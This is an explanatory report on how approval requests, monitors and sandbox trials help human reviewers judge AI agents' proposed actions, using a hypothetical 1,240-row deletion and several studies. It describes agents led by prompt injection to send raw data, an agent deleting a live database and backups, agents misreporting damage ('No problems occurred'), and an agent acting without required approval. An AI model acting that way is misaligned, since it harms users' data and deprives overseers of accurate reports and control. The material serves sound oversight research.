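# How much explanation AI recommendations need for human reviewers to judge proposed actions

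## What a reviewer has to judge before approving an AI's action

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks by taking actions as well as writing text. It is built around a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, with tools that let it run commands, edit files, search a mailbox or send messages. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* describes agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment with some autonomy, using tools as needed to reach specific goals.

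Many agents ask a person for permission before taking some actions. An action awaiting permission is a *proposed action*. The person who approves, changes or rejects it is the *reviewer*, and everything on the reviewer's screen at that moment is the *approval request*. Medicine has a similar arrangement, where a system recommends a treatment and a doctor accepts or refuses it. It is hard to decide how much the request must explain for the reviewer to make an informed decision, because a reviewer with too little information has to guess, but too much may lead them to stop reading.

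One reason to have a person approve an agent's actions is that a web page or email can contain hidden instructions that steer the agent (prompt injection). *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, a January 2026 notice from NIST, the US standards agency, also lists harmful actions that models take without interference from an attacker.

### How a proposed action reaches a person

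The model produces a *tool call*, a short structured message that names a tool and gives its input, and ordinary software around the model carries it out. That software is also where the pause for review happens. According to documentation from LangChain, a company whose toolkit developers use to build agents, the software checks each tool call in the model's response against a policy the developer set beforehand. The policy might let the agent read data without review but require approval to write a file or run a database command. When a call needs approval, the software saves the agent's state, waits for a decision, and runs the call only if the reviewer approves it.

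The AI company Anthropic has a similar mechanism for agents built on its Claude models. The developer's application mainly receives the tool's name and input, and Anthropic's sample code shows the reviewer roughly that, followed by a yes-or-no prompt. Developers who want the reviewer to see more have to build that themselves.

Reviewers usually have more choices than yes and no. LangChain offers four: approve the call, edit it, reject it with feedback, or respond when the agent has asked a question instead of proposing an action. Anthropic's list also includes "approve and remember", which lets matching calls skip the prompt, and redirecting the agent with a new instruction. LangChain warns that heavily editing a call can lead the model to rethink its approach and run the tool several times.

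Agents can also ask people questions. Claude can pause to ask up to four multiple-choice questions, each with two to four options. But neither company's list includes an option for a reviewer to ask the agent a question and hold the action until it answers. The closest option is to reject the call and put the question in the feedback.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 production agent systems as of April 2026 and found that 15 had people approve individual operations. All 21 relied on people somehow, if only to set limits on what the agent could touch. Practice has changed since then. When someone uses a current version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in a terminal or the VS Code editor, a second model by default reviews most actions in place of the user. A person still reviews actions in manual mode and wherever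 the user has written a rule that forces a prompt. In plan mode, the user approves or edits a whole plan before the agent changes any source file. Anthropic advises against treating the second model as a replacement for review on sensitive operations. If other products go the same way, human approval will become less routine, and people will keep it more for work they worry about.

### The 1,240 rows

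In a hypothetical case, a software company tells an agent to remove the test accounts from its customer database. These are fake customers that developers create to try out new features, and many have accumulated among the real ones over the years. The agent looks through the database, writes a script, and asks to run it. The approval request contains the command, `python remove_test_accounts.py`, and one line from the agent: "Deletes 1,240 rows from the customers table." Each row is one account.

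Nothing about this looks wrong, and the reviewer still knows very little. Even the figure of 1,240 comes from the agent's line and not from the command. From the command alone, the reviewer cannot tell:

- which accounts the script picks, and by what rule (if the rule is "the email address contains *test*", a real customer at a firm called Contest Travel goes too);
- whether the number of accounts it picks is about right or ten times too high;
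- whether the script will run on the live database or on a practice copy;
- what else goes with the rows, since many databases can delete a customer's orders and invoices along with the account;
- whether there is a recent backup, and whether anyone has ever restored from it;
- where the agent got its idea of what a test account is, and whether some accounts gave it trouble.

This list is based on five questions that come up for nearly any proposed action: what exactly will happen, whether it is what somebody asked for, what could go wrong, whether anyone can undo it, and what the AI is unsure of.

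The first two are harder to separate than they look. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, argue that a reviewer needs to know what the user allowed, what is about to happen, and how earlier steps connect the two. In their example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only summary totals. While working, the agent reads a vendor's note with hidden instructions and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has permitted the tool and approved the recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. The problem lies entirely in how the agent created the file. Hossain and colleagues call this a *cumulative* violation. A *local* violation, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the request itself. The database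 script could go wrong cumulatively if the agent had copied its rule for spotting test accounts from an outdated document ten steps earlier.

A reviewer also has to judge whether the action matches what the user meant by the instruction. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody can judge whether "delete all .tmp files in the project directory" is safe without knowing the project and how its owner works, and that real instructions are often as loose as "fix this bug". Similarly, "remove the test accounts" may or may not include the demo accounts that the sales team shows to prospective customers, and the agent may have decided that without telling anyone. Wang and colleagues conclude that people have to stay involved, because only the user knows what the user meant. That seems right, but it assumes that the reviewer and the user are the same person. A database administrator who approves an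 action on a colleague's behalf has to guess at the intention, much as the agent did, and needs at least to see the original instruction.

Whether anyone can undo an action depends mostly on things outside the action. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a rental-management platform, and all its backups in nine seconds, and a 30-hour outage followed, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* traced the damage to the setup around the agent. An error in staging, the test environment, reached live storage because the agent's credentials had broad permissions. The hosting provider's interface let one call wipe a storage volume and its backups without confirmation, and the backups were on the same volume as the live data. Above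 all, a reviewer would have needed to know that the call reached live data and would also delete the backups, and a delete command alone may not show either fact.

A reviewer has to consider what the agent didn't check as well as what it doubts. The agent may have found 30 accounts that could have been real, but if it never checked whether any invoices are attached to the 1,240 rows, it has no doubt about that to report. For this reason, Hossain and colleagues built a monitor, a program that records what the agent does, with three possible verdicts: allowed, violation and unknown. The verdict is "unknown" when the record is incomplete, so that missing evidence isn't mistaken for safety.

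### Kinds of explanation

*Explanation* here means any information that comes with a proposed action and helps the reviewer judge it. It is useful to distinguish six kinds, because an approval request can include plenty of one kind and none of another.

| Kind | In the database example | Question it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the action | The script's text, and the database it will run on | What exactly will happen? |
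| Effects | 1,240 accounts and 310 linked invoices disappear | What will happen, what could go wrong, can anyone undo it? |
| Evidence | The list of matched accounts with their last login dates; the steps that produced the rule | Is this what somebody asked for? Is the rest of the request true? |
| Stated reasons | "These accounts match the naming pattern for test data" | Why this action? |
| Alternatives | Deactivate the accounts now and delete them in a month | Is there a safer way to the same end? |
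| Uncertainty | "30 accounts match the pattern but have made payments" | Where should the reviewer look first? |

How much a reviewer can rely on information depends largely on where it comes from. *Stated reasons* are the AI's own account of why it proposes the action. An *effects report* records what an action was observed to change, read or send, for example when the script was run on a copy of the database. An *execution record*, often called a trace, lists the steps the agent has taken so far and can serve as evidence. The agent's line about 1,240 rows is a claim until something other than the agent has counted the rows, even though it looks like an effects report.

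Hossain and colleagues strongly favor observation. Their design principles call for the user's original restriction word for word, the exact action, its combined consequence, and links from each consequence to recorded events, with gaps left visible. They do not call for the agent's reasons. Omitting reasons is probably right when the reviewer is checking whether an action sends data that the user said must not leave, since a good reason would not make the transfer acceptable. It is less clearly right for a treatment recommendation, where the doctor is usually choosing between several permissible options and wants to know why the AI recommended this one. However, the AI's stated reasons may not match what actually produced its choice.

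### Wrong approvals and wrong refusals

A reviewer can err by accepting a wrong AI recommendation (*overreliance*) or by rejecting a correct one (*underreliance*). *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) uses the term *appropriate reliance* for accepting a correct recommendation or correcting a wrong one. Overreliance is the more frequent error in experiments, and adding explanations has often failed to reduce it.

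Vasconcelos and colleagues see overreliance as partly a choice about effort. People weigh the trouble of checking against the ease of agreeing, so whether they check depends heavily on the *verification cost*, the time and effort it takes to find out whether a proposal is right. Reading 1,240 customer records one at a time is slow, but reading a list of the 30 that have made payments takes a minute and would catch many of the same mistakes.

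For agents that ask permission, Hossain and colleagues measure the two kinds of failure with a pair of rates. The *unsafe approval rate* is the share of harmful or forbidden proposals that reviewers approve. The *legitimate approval rate* is the share of acceptable proposals that they approve. Neither means much alone. Suppose that an agent makes 100 proposals, of which 10 are unsafe and 90 are fine, and that four reviewers go through them (the numbers are invented):

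| Reviewer | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | Right decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 0% (0 of 10) | 0% (0 of 90) | 10 |
| Approves everything | 100% (10 of 10) | 100% (90 of 90) | 90 |
| Tosses a coin, on average | 50% (5 of 10) | 50% (45 of 90) | 50 |
| Reads the requests | 30% (3 of 10) | 90% (81 of 90) | 88 |

The reviewer who rejects everything approves no unsafe proposals, but makes the agent useless. The number of correct decisions is also a poor way to compare reviewers, because unsafe proposals are rare. The reviewer who approves everything gets 90 right, while the one who reads the proposals gets 88. The difference between the approval rates for safe and unsafe proposals distinguishes the reviewer who reads them. For the other three, that difference is zero, so their decisions are unrelated to whether a proposal is safe.

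Hossain and colleagues had 80 unpaid volunteers make 12 approval decisions each, half of them on malicious proposals, with 20 people on each of four interfaces. With a conventional prompt, a short description of the next action, people approved 55.0% of the malicious proposals and 91.7% of the legitimate ones. With the exact input, the user's original restriction and a full log of earlier steps, they approved 32.5% and 87.5%. Approvals fell by more than 22 points for malicious proposals and by about 4 for legitimate ones, so the added information seems to have helped people tell the two apart, not just made them warier. The median decision time rose from 16.3 to 38.6 seconds. These are raw figures from a small study, and the participants may well have checked more carefully than reviewers who rarely see a malicious request, because they knew they were in an experiment and half the requests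 were malicious.

### Explanations owed to the people affected

If the reviewer approves the script and Contest Travel loses its account, the firm will want to know why this happened, who is responsible and how to get the account back. The reviewer needed a different explanation before approving the script.

European law treats overseeing an AI system separately from explaining its decisions to the people affected. Under the AI Act text as of July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people who oversee high-risk AI systems must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, override it, and stop it. These duties apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems that serve as safety components in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification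 of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). A database clean-up would not normally count as high-risk, and the article requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate", without setting an amount of explanation. The European Commission's *Article 86* page covers the right of people significantly harmed by certain high-risk decisions to learn, after the decision has been made, what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were.

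Because the timing differs, so does the purpose. *What goes into an explanation?*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, describes the primary aim of explaining an AI-assisted decision as justifying the result to the person it affects, who can then challenge it. The data behind a decision can interest both that person and a reviewer, and the ICO distinguishes affected people from the staff whose decisions the system supports. But an explanation meant to justify a result is poorly suited to someone who has yet to decide. It would give the reviewer of the 1,240 deletions an argument for approving them, when the reviewer needs a way to find Contest Travel on the list.

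## What the request must show about the action and its effects

When an agent asks to run a command, the approval request usually contains the command and perhaps a line about what it does. In the database example, that was not enough for a reviewer to find Contest Travel among the 1,240 accounts. Clearer wording would not have helped much, because a command's effects depend on code and files outside it.

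*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks a coding agent to clear out the files left over from the last build and compile the project again. The agent proposes `make clean && make`. The first half of the command runs whatever instructions the project's developers wrote under "clean" in a file called the Makefile. In one workspace, those instructions delete a folder of build files, which the second `make` then recreates, but in another they delete the source code and the project's version history. The command is identical in both cases, so a reviewer who reads nothing else has to guess whether it is safe to approve.

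File edits avoid this problem because the agent's tool call contains the new text. The request can then include a *diff*, which shows exactly which lines the edit would add, remove or alter, and so leaves little out. But a command such as `make clean` or `python remove_test_accounts.py` mostly points to instructions stored somewhere else.

### Approvals in 290 damage reports

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 207 describe confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, and the rest describe flaws that had not yet led to demonstrated harm.

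In 31 reports, an uninformative approval request was among the causes. One example is `python3 setup.py`, which looks like a routine installation but runs whatever the file contains. Long commands can be just as hard to judge. In another example, the user wanted to replace one word in a file, and the agent proposed a chain of shell commands that checked whether the file existed, replaced the word, and then searched the file for both the old and new words. A reviewer who isn't fluent in shell syntax would struggle to find the part that changes the file.

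People publish reports when something has gone wrong, so 31 out of 290 doesn't show how often approval requests mislead people in ordinary use. Better requests would also have made no difference in many of the other cases. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, although Zhong and colleagues think people do this partly because prompts are frequent and uninformative.

The agent's own account is a poor substitute for a record of effects. In 68% of the reports of harm or attacks that recorded how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had happened. One agent wrote "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file. Finding out afterwards is often too late, since 40% of the reports that recorded whether recovery was possible involved permanent loss of at least some data.

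For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115. Participants understood an agent mainly through what they could see and review, such as changed files and logs, and were much less sure what data it used or what it did in the background. When deciding on a request, they considered how far the action reached, how risky it was and whether it fit the task. These are hard to judge from a command alone.

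### Four versions of the same request

Besides the conventional prompt and the full log, the experiment by Hossain and colleagues tested two other interfaces. The scenarios covered email and calendars, cloud documents and purchasing, and the workflows ran to as many as 12 steps. The 80 volunteers made 960 decisions in all:

| Interface | What it showed | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | Comprehension | Median time |
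|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | A short description of the next action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | Also the exact input to the tool, such as the file and the recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Chronological log | Also the user's original restriction and every earlier step in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Consequence view | The same facts as the log, arranged around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

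The last interface is Hossain and colleagues' Cumulative Consent Ledger. In their invoice example, the screen starts with the user's restriction, "summary totals only", followed by the history of report.csv and the exact transfer awaiting approval. Just above the buttons is a short statement that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that the transfer would send it to the auditor. The interface does not label this a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the statement with the restriction.

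A reviewer with the chronological log could have worked out the same thing, but only by noticing two entries among the others and connecting them. One records that the agent selected raw rows, and a later one records that it wrote the file.

This design separates the possible benefit of adding facts from that of organizing them better. Unsafe approvals fell by 30.8 percentage points between the first interface and the last. Of these, 22.5 points came with the added facts, about half from the exact input and half from the restriction and the log. The remaining 8.3 points came from rearranging the facts. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated the benefit of organization at 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Because the interval includes zero, the rearrangement may have had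 no effect on people's decisions.

On comprehension, people scored about 5 points higher with the consequence view than with the log, but again the interval includes zero. The clearest benefit was speed. The consequence view saved roughly 5 seconds on a typical decision, and that interval just excludes zero. But people found both fuller interfaces more demanding than the conventional prompt, rating them 44.3 and 43.0 on a standard workload questionnaire, against 27.3 for the prompt.

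On this evidence, a developer who can make only one improvement should add the missing facts rather than rearrange the existing ones. It is less clear how much each fact helps, because the third interface added the user's restriction and the log together. The difference matters because the restriction is a line or two, while the log can be very long. The restriction and the exact action should be enough for a local violation, such as a forbidden recipient. For a cumulative violation, such as the invoice transfer, the reviewer also needs the part of the history that shows what is in the file.

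The exact figures should be treated with caution. The unpaid volunteers came from social media communities and may differ a lot from professional reviewers. Hossain and colleagues did not publish an analysis plan before collecting the data, and they describe the results as exploratory. Even with the best interface, people approved 29 of 120 malicious proposals while every relevant fact was on the screen.

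The consequence view also failed to help when a violation depended on a chain of several steps, for instance when restricted data passed through more than one intermediate file. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 of these malicious proposals with the log and 7 of 30 with the consequence view. Long workflows in general did not cause the same trouble. In the 12-step ones, unsafe approvals were 20 of 60 with the log and 13 of 60 with the consequence view. These groups are small and they overlap, but a single sentence may be too short to explain a chain of dependencies. Hossain and colleagues suggest a small diagram of where the data came from, or a derivation the reviewer can follow step by step.

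### Four principles and the evidence for them

Hossain and colleagues based the consequence view on four principles. They tested the principles only together, so the support for each one comes partly from argument and partly from tests of the underlying software.

One principle is to restate the user's instruction word for word. Otherwise, reviewers compare the action with what they remember asking for, perhaps an hour ago. The monitor that tracks the agent's steps also depended heavily on the instruction. In tests without human reviewers, it caught 86% of the cumulative violations, but only 37.5% when Hossain and colleagues removed the comparison with the user's restriction. False alarms on harmless actions also rose from about 4% to 12.5%. A general warning that an action is sensitive is therefore a poor substitute for stating what the user ruled out.

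The request should show the exact action, taken from the software's record, not the agent's paraphrase. The approval should apply only to what the reviewer saw. If the file or the recipient changes after the reviewer approves, the software should check again, or the agent will carry out an action the reviewer didn't approve.

The request should also state what the pending action and the steps before it would do together. In the invoice example, "send report.csv to the auditor" is accurate but misleading, because the reviewer needs to know that the auditor would receive raw invoice rows.

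Finally, the request should link each claim to its evidence and mark where evidence is missing. A consequence statement saves the reviewer work only if it is correct, and the monitor is sometimes wrong. In one test with 120 violations, it flagged 107, missed 7 and returned "unknown" for 6. When Hossain and colleagues withheld part of the record, it caught only about 64% of the cumulative violations. A reviewer who cannot check the statement against the evidence has to trust the monitor instead of the agent. Hossain and colleagues propose a further study in which some summaries are deliberately wrong, to find out whether reviewers would notice. Until someone runs such a study, we won't know how much protection the links give, since reviewers may not open them.

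### Running the command before approving it

The monitor in the invoice example can work out the effect of the next step from the tool call, because sending a file to someone does roughly what it appears to do. It can't do this for commands like `make clean`, whose effects depend on the workspace. To find those effects, the software can run the command somewhere harmless and check the result.

Wu and colleagues built a system called Caper that does this for every command a coding agent proposes:

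1. The software saves a snapshot of the agent's container, an isolated environment that holds the project's files and has no network access.
2. It runs the command in the container and records the files it touches, the programs it starts, the connections it attempts and the text it prints. The agent doesn't see the result yet.
3. It compares the files before and after, then condenses the whole record into an effects report.
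4. An approver reads the user's task, the conversation so far, the command and the effects report. It allows or blocks the command and gives a short reason.
5. If the approver allows the command, the software keeps the changed files and passes the output to the agent, so the command runs only once. If the approver blocks it, the software restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason, so that the agent can look for a safer way.

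The approver in step 4 is a language model, not a person.

The record needs condensing because the raw version is nearly unreadable. The median raw record was 62.5 kilobytes, mostly routine activity such as programs loading their own components. The median effects report was 0.9 kilobytes, and the software caps each report at 8. The report keeps lasting changes to files, with the altered lines when a file is small. It also keeps attempted connections, printed output, and any reading of files that hold passwords or keys. Where data could have leaked, the report lists what the program had read beforehand. If the events don't fit, the software groups them by folder and then reduces them to counts, and it always includes the number of events it left out.

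In one test, an agent proposed running a script that was supposed to check the project's dependencies, the outside software it relies on. According to the effects report, the script changed no files, but it read a file of credentials and tried to contact outside servers. Nothing in the command or the user's request indicated that it would do this. The approver blocked the script because a dependency check doesn't require reading credentials or contacting those servers.

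### More context or more evidence

An approver that is unsure about a command could use two different kinds of help: more background about the task, or an observation of what the command does. Wu and colleagues compared them on 102 dangerous tasks, in each of which a harmless-looking command runs a tool that also deletes or overwrites a file it should leave alone. Every dangerous task had a safe twin with the same request, the same command and a harmless tool. Without any approver, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. With one, the results depended heavily on what it saw:

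| What the approver model saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins it blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The command alone | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| The full conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The full conversation and a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The command and the observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |
| The full conversation and the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

More context prevented harm mostly by making the approver more likely to block any action, including the safe twins of dangerous tasks. A developer whose agent is blocked on more than half of its harmless commands would soon switch the approver off. Showing the approver the observed effects reduced both harmful approvals and needless blocks, because only the effects differed between a dangerous task and its safe twin.

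The result for predicted effects is relevant to any request that includes the agent's own summary, such as the line about 1,240 rows. A model made the prediction after reading the command and the files it refers to, which is about the best an agent can do without running anything. The prediction prevented as much harm as observation did, but the approver blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. Wu and colleagues attribute the blocking to the uncertainty a prediction leaves.

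An approver may still need the user's instruction, despite the 1.0% result. The hidden damage in these tasks was always something no sensible user would want, such as replacing source code with a comment that reads "removed", so an approver could recognize it without knowing the task. In real work, the same deletion can be the purpose of one task and a disaster in another. Caper's advantage was smaller on SABER, an existing set of 682 tasks with more varied kinds of harm. With Caper, 6.7% of those tasks ended in harm, compared with 14.8% for the best of the six existing systems that Wu and colleagues tested and 19.7% with no approval.

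The level of detail also mattered. When Wu and colleagues removed the altered lines from the report, leaving only the fact that a file had changed, harm rose from 7.8% to 13.7%. The increase came entirely from files that the tool had overwritten. A list of changed files makes a deletion obvious, but it shows an overwritten file only as one with a different size, much like a file the agent has legitimately edited.

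The Caper experiment is good evidence that observed effects contain the information an approver needs, but it leaves open whether people would use that information well. The approver model took about 3 seconds per decision and read the whole report every time. We shouldn't assume that a person who has already answered 30 requests that day would read every report in full. The reports are also lists of technical events, written for a model. Even among models, the benefit depended on the reader. When a weaker model that saw the full conversation was also given the effects report, it blocked far fewer safe twins (4.9% instead of 53.9%), but more of the dangerous tasks ended in harm (33.3% instead of 25.5%). The report seems to have led it to approve some actions it should have blocked. A human reviewer could make the same mistake if they see a list of effects and don't recognize which one is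 the problem.

A trial run also has limits for any reviewer. It shows one execution, and a program that depends on the date or its environment may behave differently the next time. It covers only what happens inside the sandbox, so a command that changes a remote service needs a stand-in for that service. Caper leaves direct file edits to the surrounding software, on the grounds that an edit already shows what it changes.

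Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that shows the user the observed effects of an agent's actions. It sits between the agent and the real files, letting the agent work freely but holding back its changes. At the end, the user sees which files the agent would add, modify, delete or rename, and either commits the changes or discards them. Discarding changes can't undo the reading of a sensitive file, so YoloFS asks the user when the agent tries to read one, and names the file. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage. In the other 3, the damage was still among the held-back changes, so the user could reject it. Whether a busy user would spot it probably depends on how many other changes are on the list.

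Caper's approver decides on each command, while the YoloFS user makes one decision about the total result. YoloFS requires much less work from the user, who can judge "these four files will disappear" without reading shell syntax. This approach only works for changes that software can hold back, which rules out an email or a payment.

### Commands, diffs, plans and previews

Products in use mostly show less than this. Wang and colleagues sorted the approval requests in production systems, as of April 2026, by how much information they present. The table gives their categories, with an assessment of what each leaves hidden:

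| Form | Example | What the reviewer can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt | The default in Manus, a general-purpose agent | That the agent wants to do something | Nearly everything |
| Command text | Claude Code's default for commands | The exact command | What the code behind it does |
| Command with a note on risk | Gemini CLI, Google's terminal agent, when it wants wider permissions | Why the action might be risky | Whether the danger is real in this workspace |
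| Diff | Claude Code's file edits | Every line that changes | What happens when the code runs |
| Plan | Devin, a coding agent | The steps the agent intends | What the steps turn out to do |
| Expandable layers | GitHub Copilot's agent mode | A summary, with detail on demand | Whatever the deeper layers leave out |

Wang and colleagues point out that the most informative forms, diffs and plans, are used for file edits and whole tasks, but most requests are for single commands. These are usually shown as one line of raw text, which is the least informative about the action's effect.

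Unlike a diff, a plan helps the reviewer catch a misunderstanding before any work begins. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype of the same name, in which the agent turns the user's request into a list of steps in ordinary language. The user can edit the steps directly or ask for changes in a message, and the agent doesn't start until the user accepts the plan. Suppose a user asks for a Surface laptop charger and the agent plans to search Amazon. If the user knows that only Microsoft sells the official charger, they can correct that step in a few seconds. Mozannar and colleagues point out that a plan written as a computer program would be more flexible but harder for users to understand.

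Once the work begins, Magentic-UI shows the agent's browser with an animated preview of each upcoming click. The user can pause the agent or take over the browser at any time. A separate *action guard* decides when to stop and ask. The developer labels each type of action in advance as always irreversible (such as uploading a file), maybe irreversible (clicking a button) or never irreversible (scrolling). The software asks the user before any "always" action and carries out "never" actions without asking. For a "maybe" action, a model judges whether that particular action needs approval.

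This arrangement works well when the web page shows an action's consequences, as it often does. Before an agent clicks "buy", the page usually shows the price and the delivery address, so the preview gives the user much of what an effects report would. The preview is less useful for a button labeled "apply changes" on a settings page. The user can only answer yes or no, and the accepted plan can't supply the missing information because it describes what the agent meant to do before it had seen the page.

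*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two other products that vary how much the person has to do. OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask for simple confirmation or hand the action back so that a person can change its details or add missing context. Handing it back makes sense when the reviewer has information that the agent lacks. But if the request omits the action's effects, the reviewer will be changing the details without knowing what the action would do.

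Drafts and dry runs are an easy way to get closer to observing an action's effects, and *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer them whenever the task permits. An email draft shows everything the recipient will read. In a dry run, a program lists what it would do without doing it. For instance, `make -n` prints the commands that `make` would run, so it would reveal the deletion of the source code in Wu and colleagues' example. If the Makefile called a separate script to delete the code, however, the dry run would print only the script's name. A dry run is weaker evidence than a sandbox trial because it relies on the program's description of its own behavior.

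Reviewers also need to know which actions they won't be asked to approve. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that they mostly relied either on frequent prompts or on automatic review that users could barely see or control. With one tool set to "Needs approval", the Claude chatbot sometimes took the user's message to imply permission and created an email draft without asking. A draft is fairly harmless, but a reviewer who believes that every action needs their approval will assume the requests they see are a complete record, when the agent may have taken some earlier steps without asking.

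### A better request for the 1,240 deletions

The software company could apply all this to its database without much new technology. It restores last night's backup onto a separate machine with no outside connections, runs `remove_test_accounts.py` there, and counts the rows in every table before and after. Restoring the backup has a useful side effect, since it proves that the backup works. The approval request could then look like this:

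| Part of the request | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Instruction | "Remove the test accounts from the customer database", in the words of the person who asked |
| Exact action | Run this version of the script on the live database. It deletes every account whose email address contains "test" |
| Combined consequence | 1,240 accounts and 310 linked invoices disappear. 30 of the accounts have made payments. The agent took its rule from a setup guide dated 2021 |
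| Evidence | The 30 paying accounts by name, the full list with last login dates, the row counts, and the passage in the guide |
| Unknown | Whether the billing system reacts when an account disappears, because the trial had no connection to it |

Most of this fits on one screen, and the reviewer now has to look for Contest Travel among 30 names instead of 1,240, so the request is easier to check. The request leaves out the agent's argument for the deletion because that argument might not be the agent's real reason and wouldn't help the reviewer find Contest Travel.

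The table also makes visible a mistake that built up over several steps. The original request didn't connect the script to an old guide that the agent had read ten steps earlier. A reviewer who sees the guide's date in the table may remember that, two years ago, the company changed how it names test accounts. The full log also contains the date, but the reviewer would have to scroll up several screens to find it.

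Even with this request, the reviewer could miss some problems. A real customer on a free trial hasn't paid anything and so wouldn't be among the 30. To find such customers, the reviewer would have to sort the full list by last login and look at the recent ones. The reviewer also can't tell from the effects report whether the sales team's demo accounts count as test accounts. The report can only show that they are about to be removed, so that somebody who knows the answer can object.

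The live database will also have changed a little since the backup. If a firm called Latest Fashions signs up an hour after the trial, the script will match its email address and delete its account, although no reviewer saw its name. To prevent this, reviewers should approve the list of accounts, not the rule that produced it. The software would then delete those 1,240 accounts and stop if the script tried to delete any others.

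Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools distinguish between refusing a single action and refusing a whole approach. After spotting Contest Travel, one reviewer might want the same script with a better rule, while another might prefer to deactivate the accounts for a month instead of deleting any. If reviewers can only answer "no", the agent has to guess which they meant and may propose a slightly different way of deleting 1,239 accounts.

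## When an explanation helps a reviewer catch mistakes

The improved request for the 1,240 deletions gave the reviewer the names of 30 paying customers and left out the agent's argument for the script. Both the names and the argument count as explanation, and some reviewers would find the argument easier to read. To explain why the names are more useful, we need a way to measure how much a piece of information helps someone make a decision.

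Decision theory has a standard measure, which Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, apply to explanations of AI recommendations. They describe a decision by the actions a person can choose from, the possible states of the world, how likely each state is beforehand, and a *utility*, which is a score for each action in each state. The *value of information* is the gain in expected utility (the average score, weighted by probability) from seeing a signal before choosing:

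$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[\max_{a}\, \mathbb{E}\big[u(a,s) \mid v\big]\Big] - \max_{a}\, \mathbb{E}\big[u(a,s)\big]$$

Here *v* is the signal, *a* the action, *s* the true state and *u* the utility. The first term is the average score of someone who sees the signal and takes the best action each time. The second is the best average score without the signal.

Take the agent from earlier that makes 100 proposals, of which 90 are fine and 10 are harmful. Suppose that approving a fine proposal scores 1 point, approving a harmful one costs 20, and rejecting anything scores 0. With no further information, approving everything scores 90 − 200 = −110, so the best policy is to reject everything and score 0. Now suppose that an automatic check flags 8 of the 10 harmful proposals, and 9 of the fine ones by mistake:

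| | Fine | Harmful | Score if approved | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 8 | 9 − 160 = −151 | Reject |
| Not flagged | 81 | 2 | 81 − 40 = 41 | Approve |

The reviewer now scores 41 instead of 0, so the check is worth 0.41 points per proposal. A perfect check would be worth 0.90.

The same check has no value in this sense if it can't change the reviewer's decision. If approving a harmful proposal loses only 1 point, for example, approving everything scores 80. Approving the flagged group scores 9 − 8 = 1, which is still better than rejecting it, so a sensible reviewer would approve everything with or without the flag.

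### Explanations built from what the reviewer already has

Many AI explanations consist of information the person already has. Suppose a doctor has a patient's chest X-ray and an AI's risk score, and the software highlights the parts of the image that most affected the score. Guo and colleagues prove that such highlights would add nothing for an ideal reasoner. Their Proposition 1 covers any explanation computed only from the case and the AI's recommendation, when the person already has both.

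The proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which says that if someone could produce one signal from another without knowing the true state of the world, the signal they produce can't be worth more than the original. Software produces the highlights from the X-ray and the score, without knowing whether the patient is ill. Adding the highlights therefore can't make the X-ray and score worth more, and it can't make them worth less because a reasoner can ignore the highlights. By the same argument, the score itself adds nothing if the reasoner has everything the model used.

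Guo and colleagues conclude that anyone who explains evidence a reviewer can already see is assuming that people don't make full use of that evidence. That assumption is reasonable. No doctor knows exactly how every possible X-ray relates to the disease, as an ideal reasoner would, and a person may take in the evidence imprecisely. The explanation can help only by saving effort, which it can do if it is easier to read than the evidence itself.

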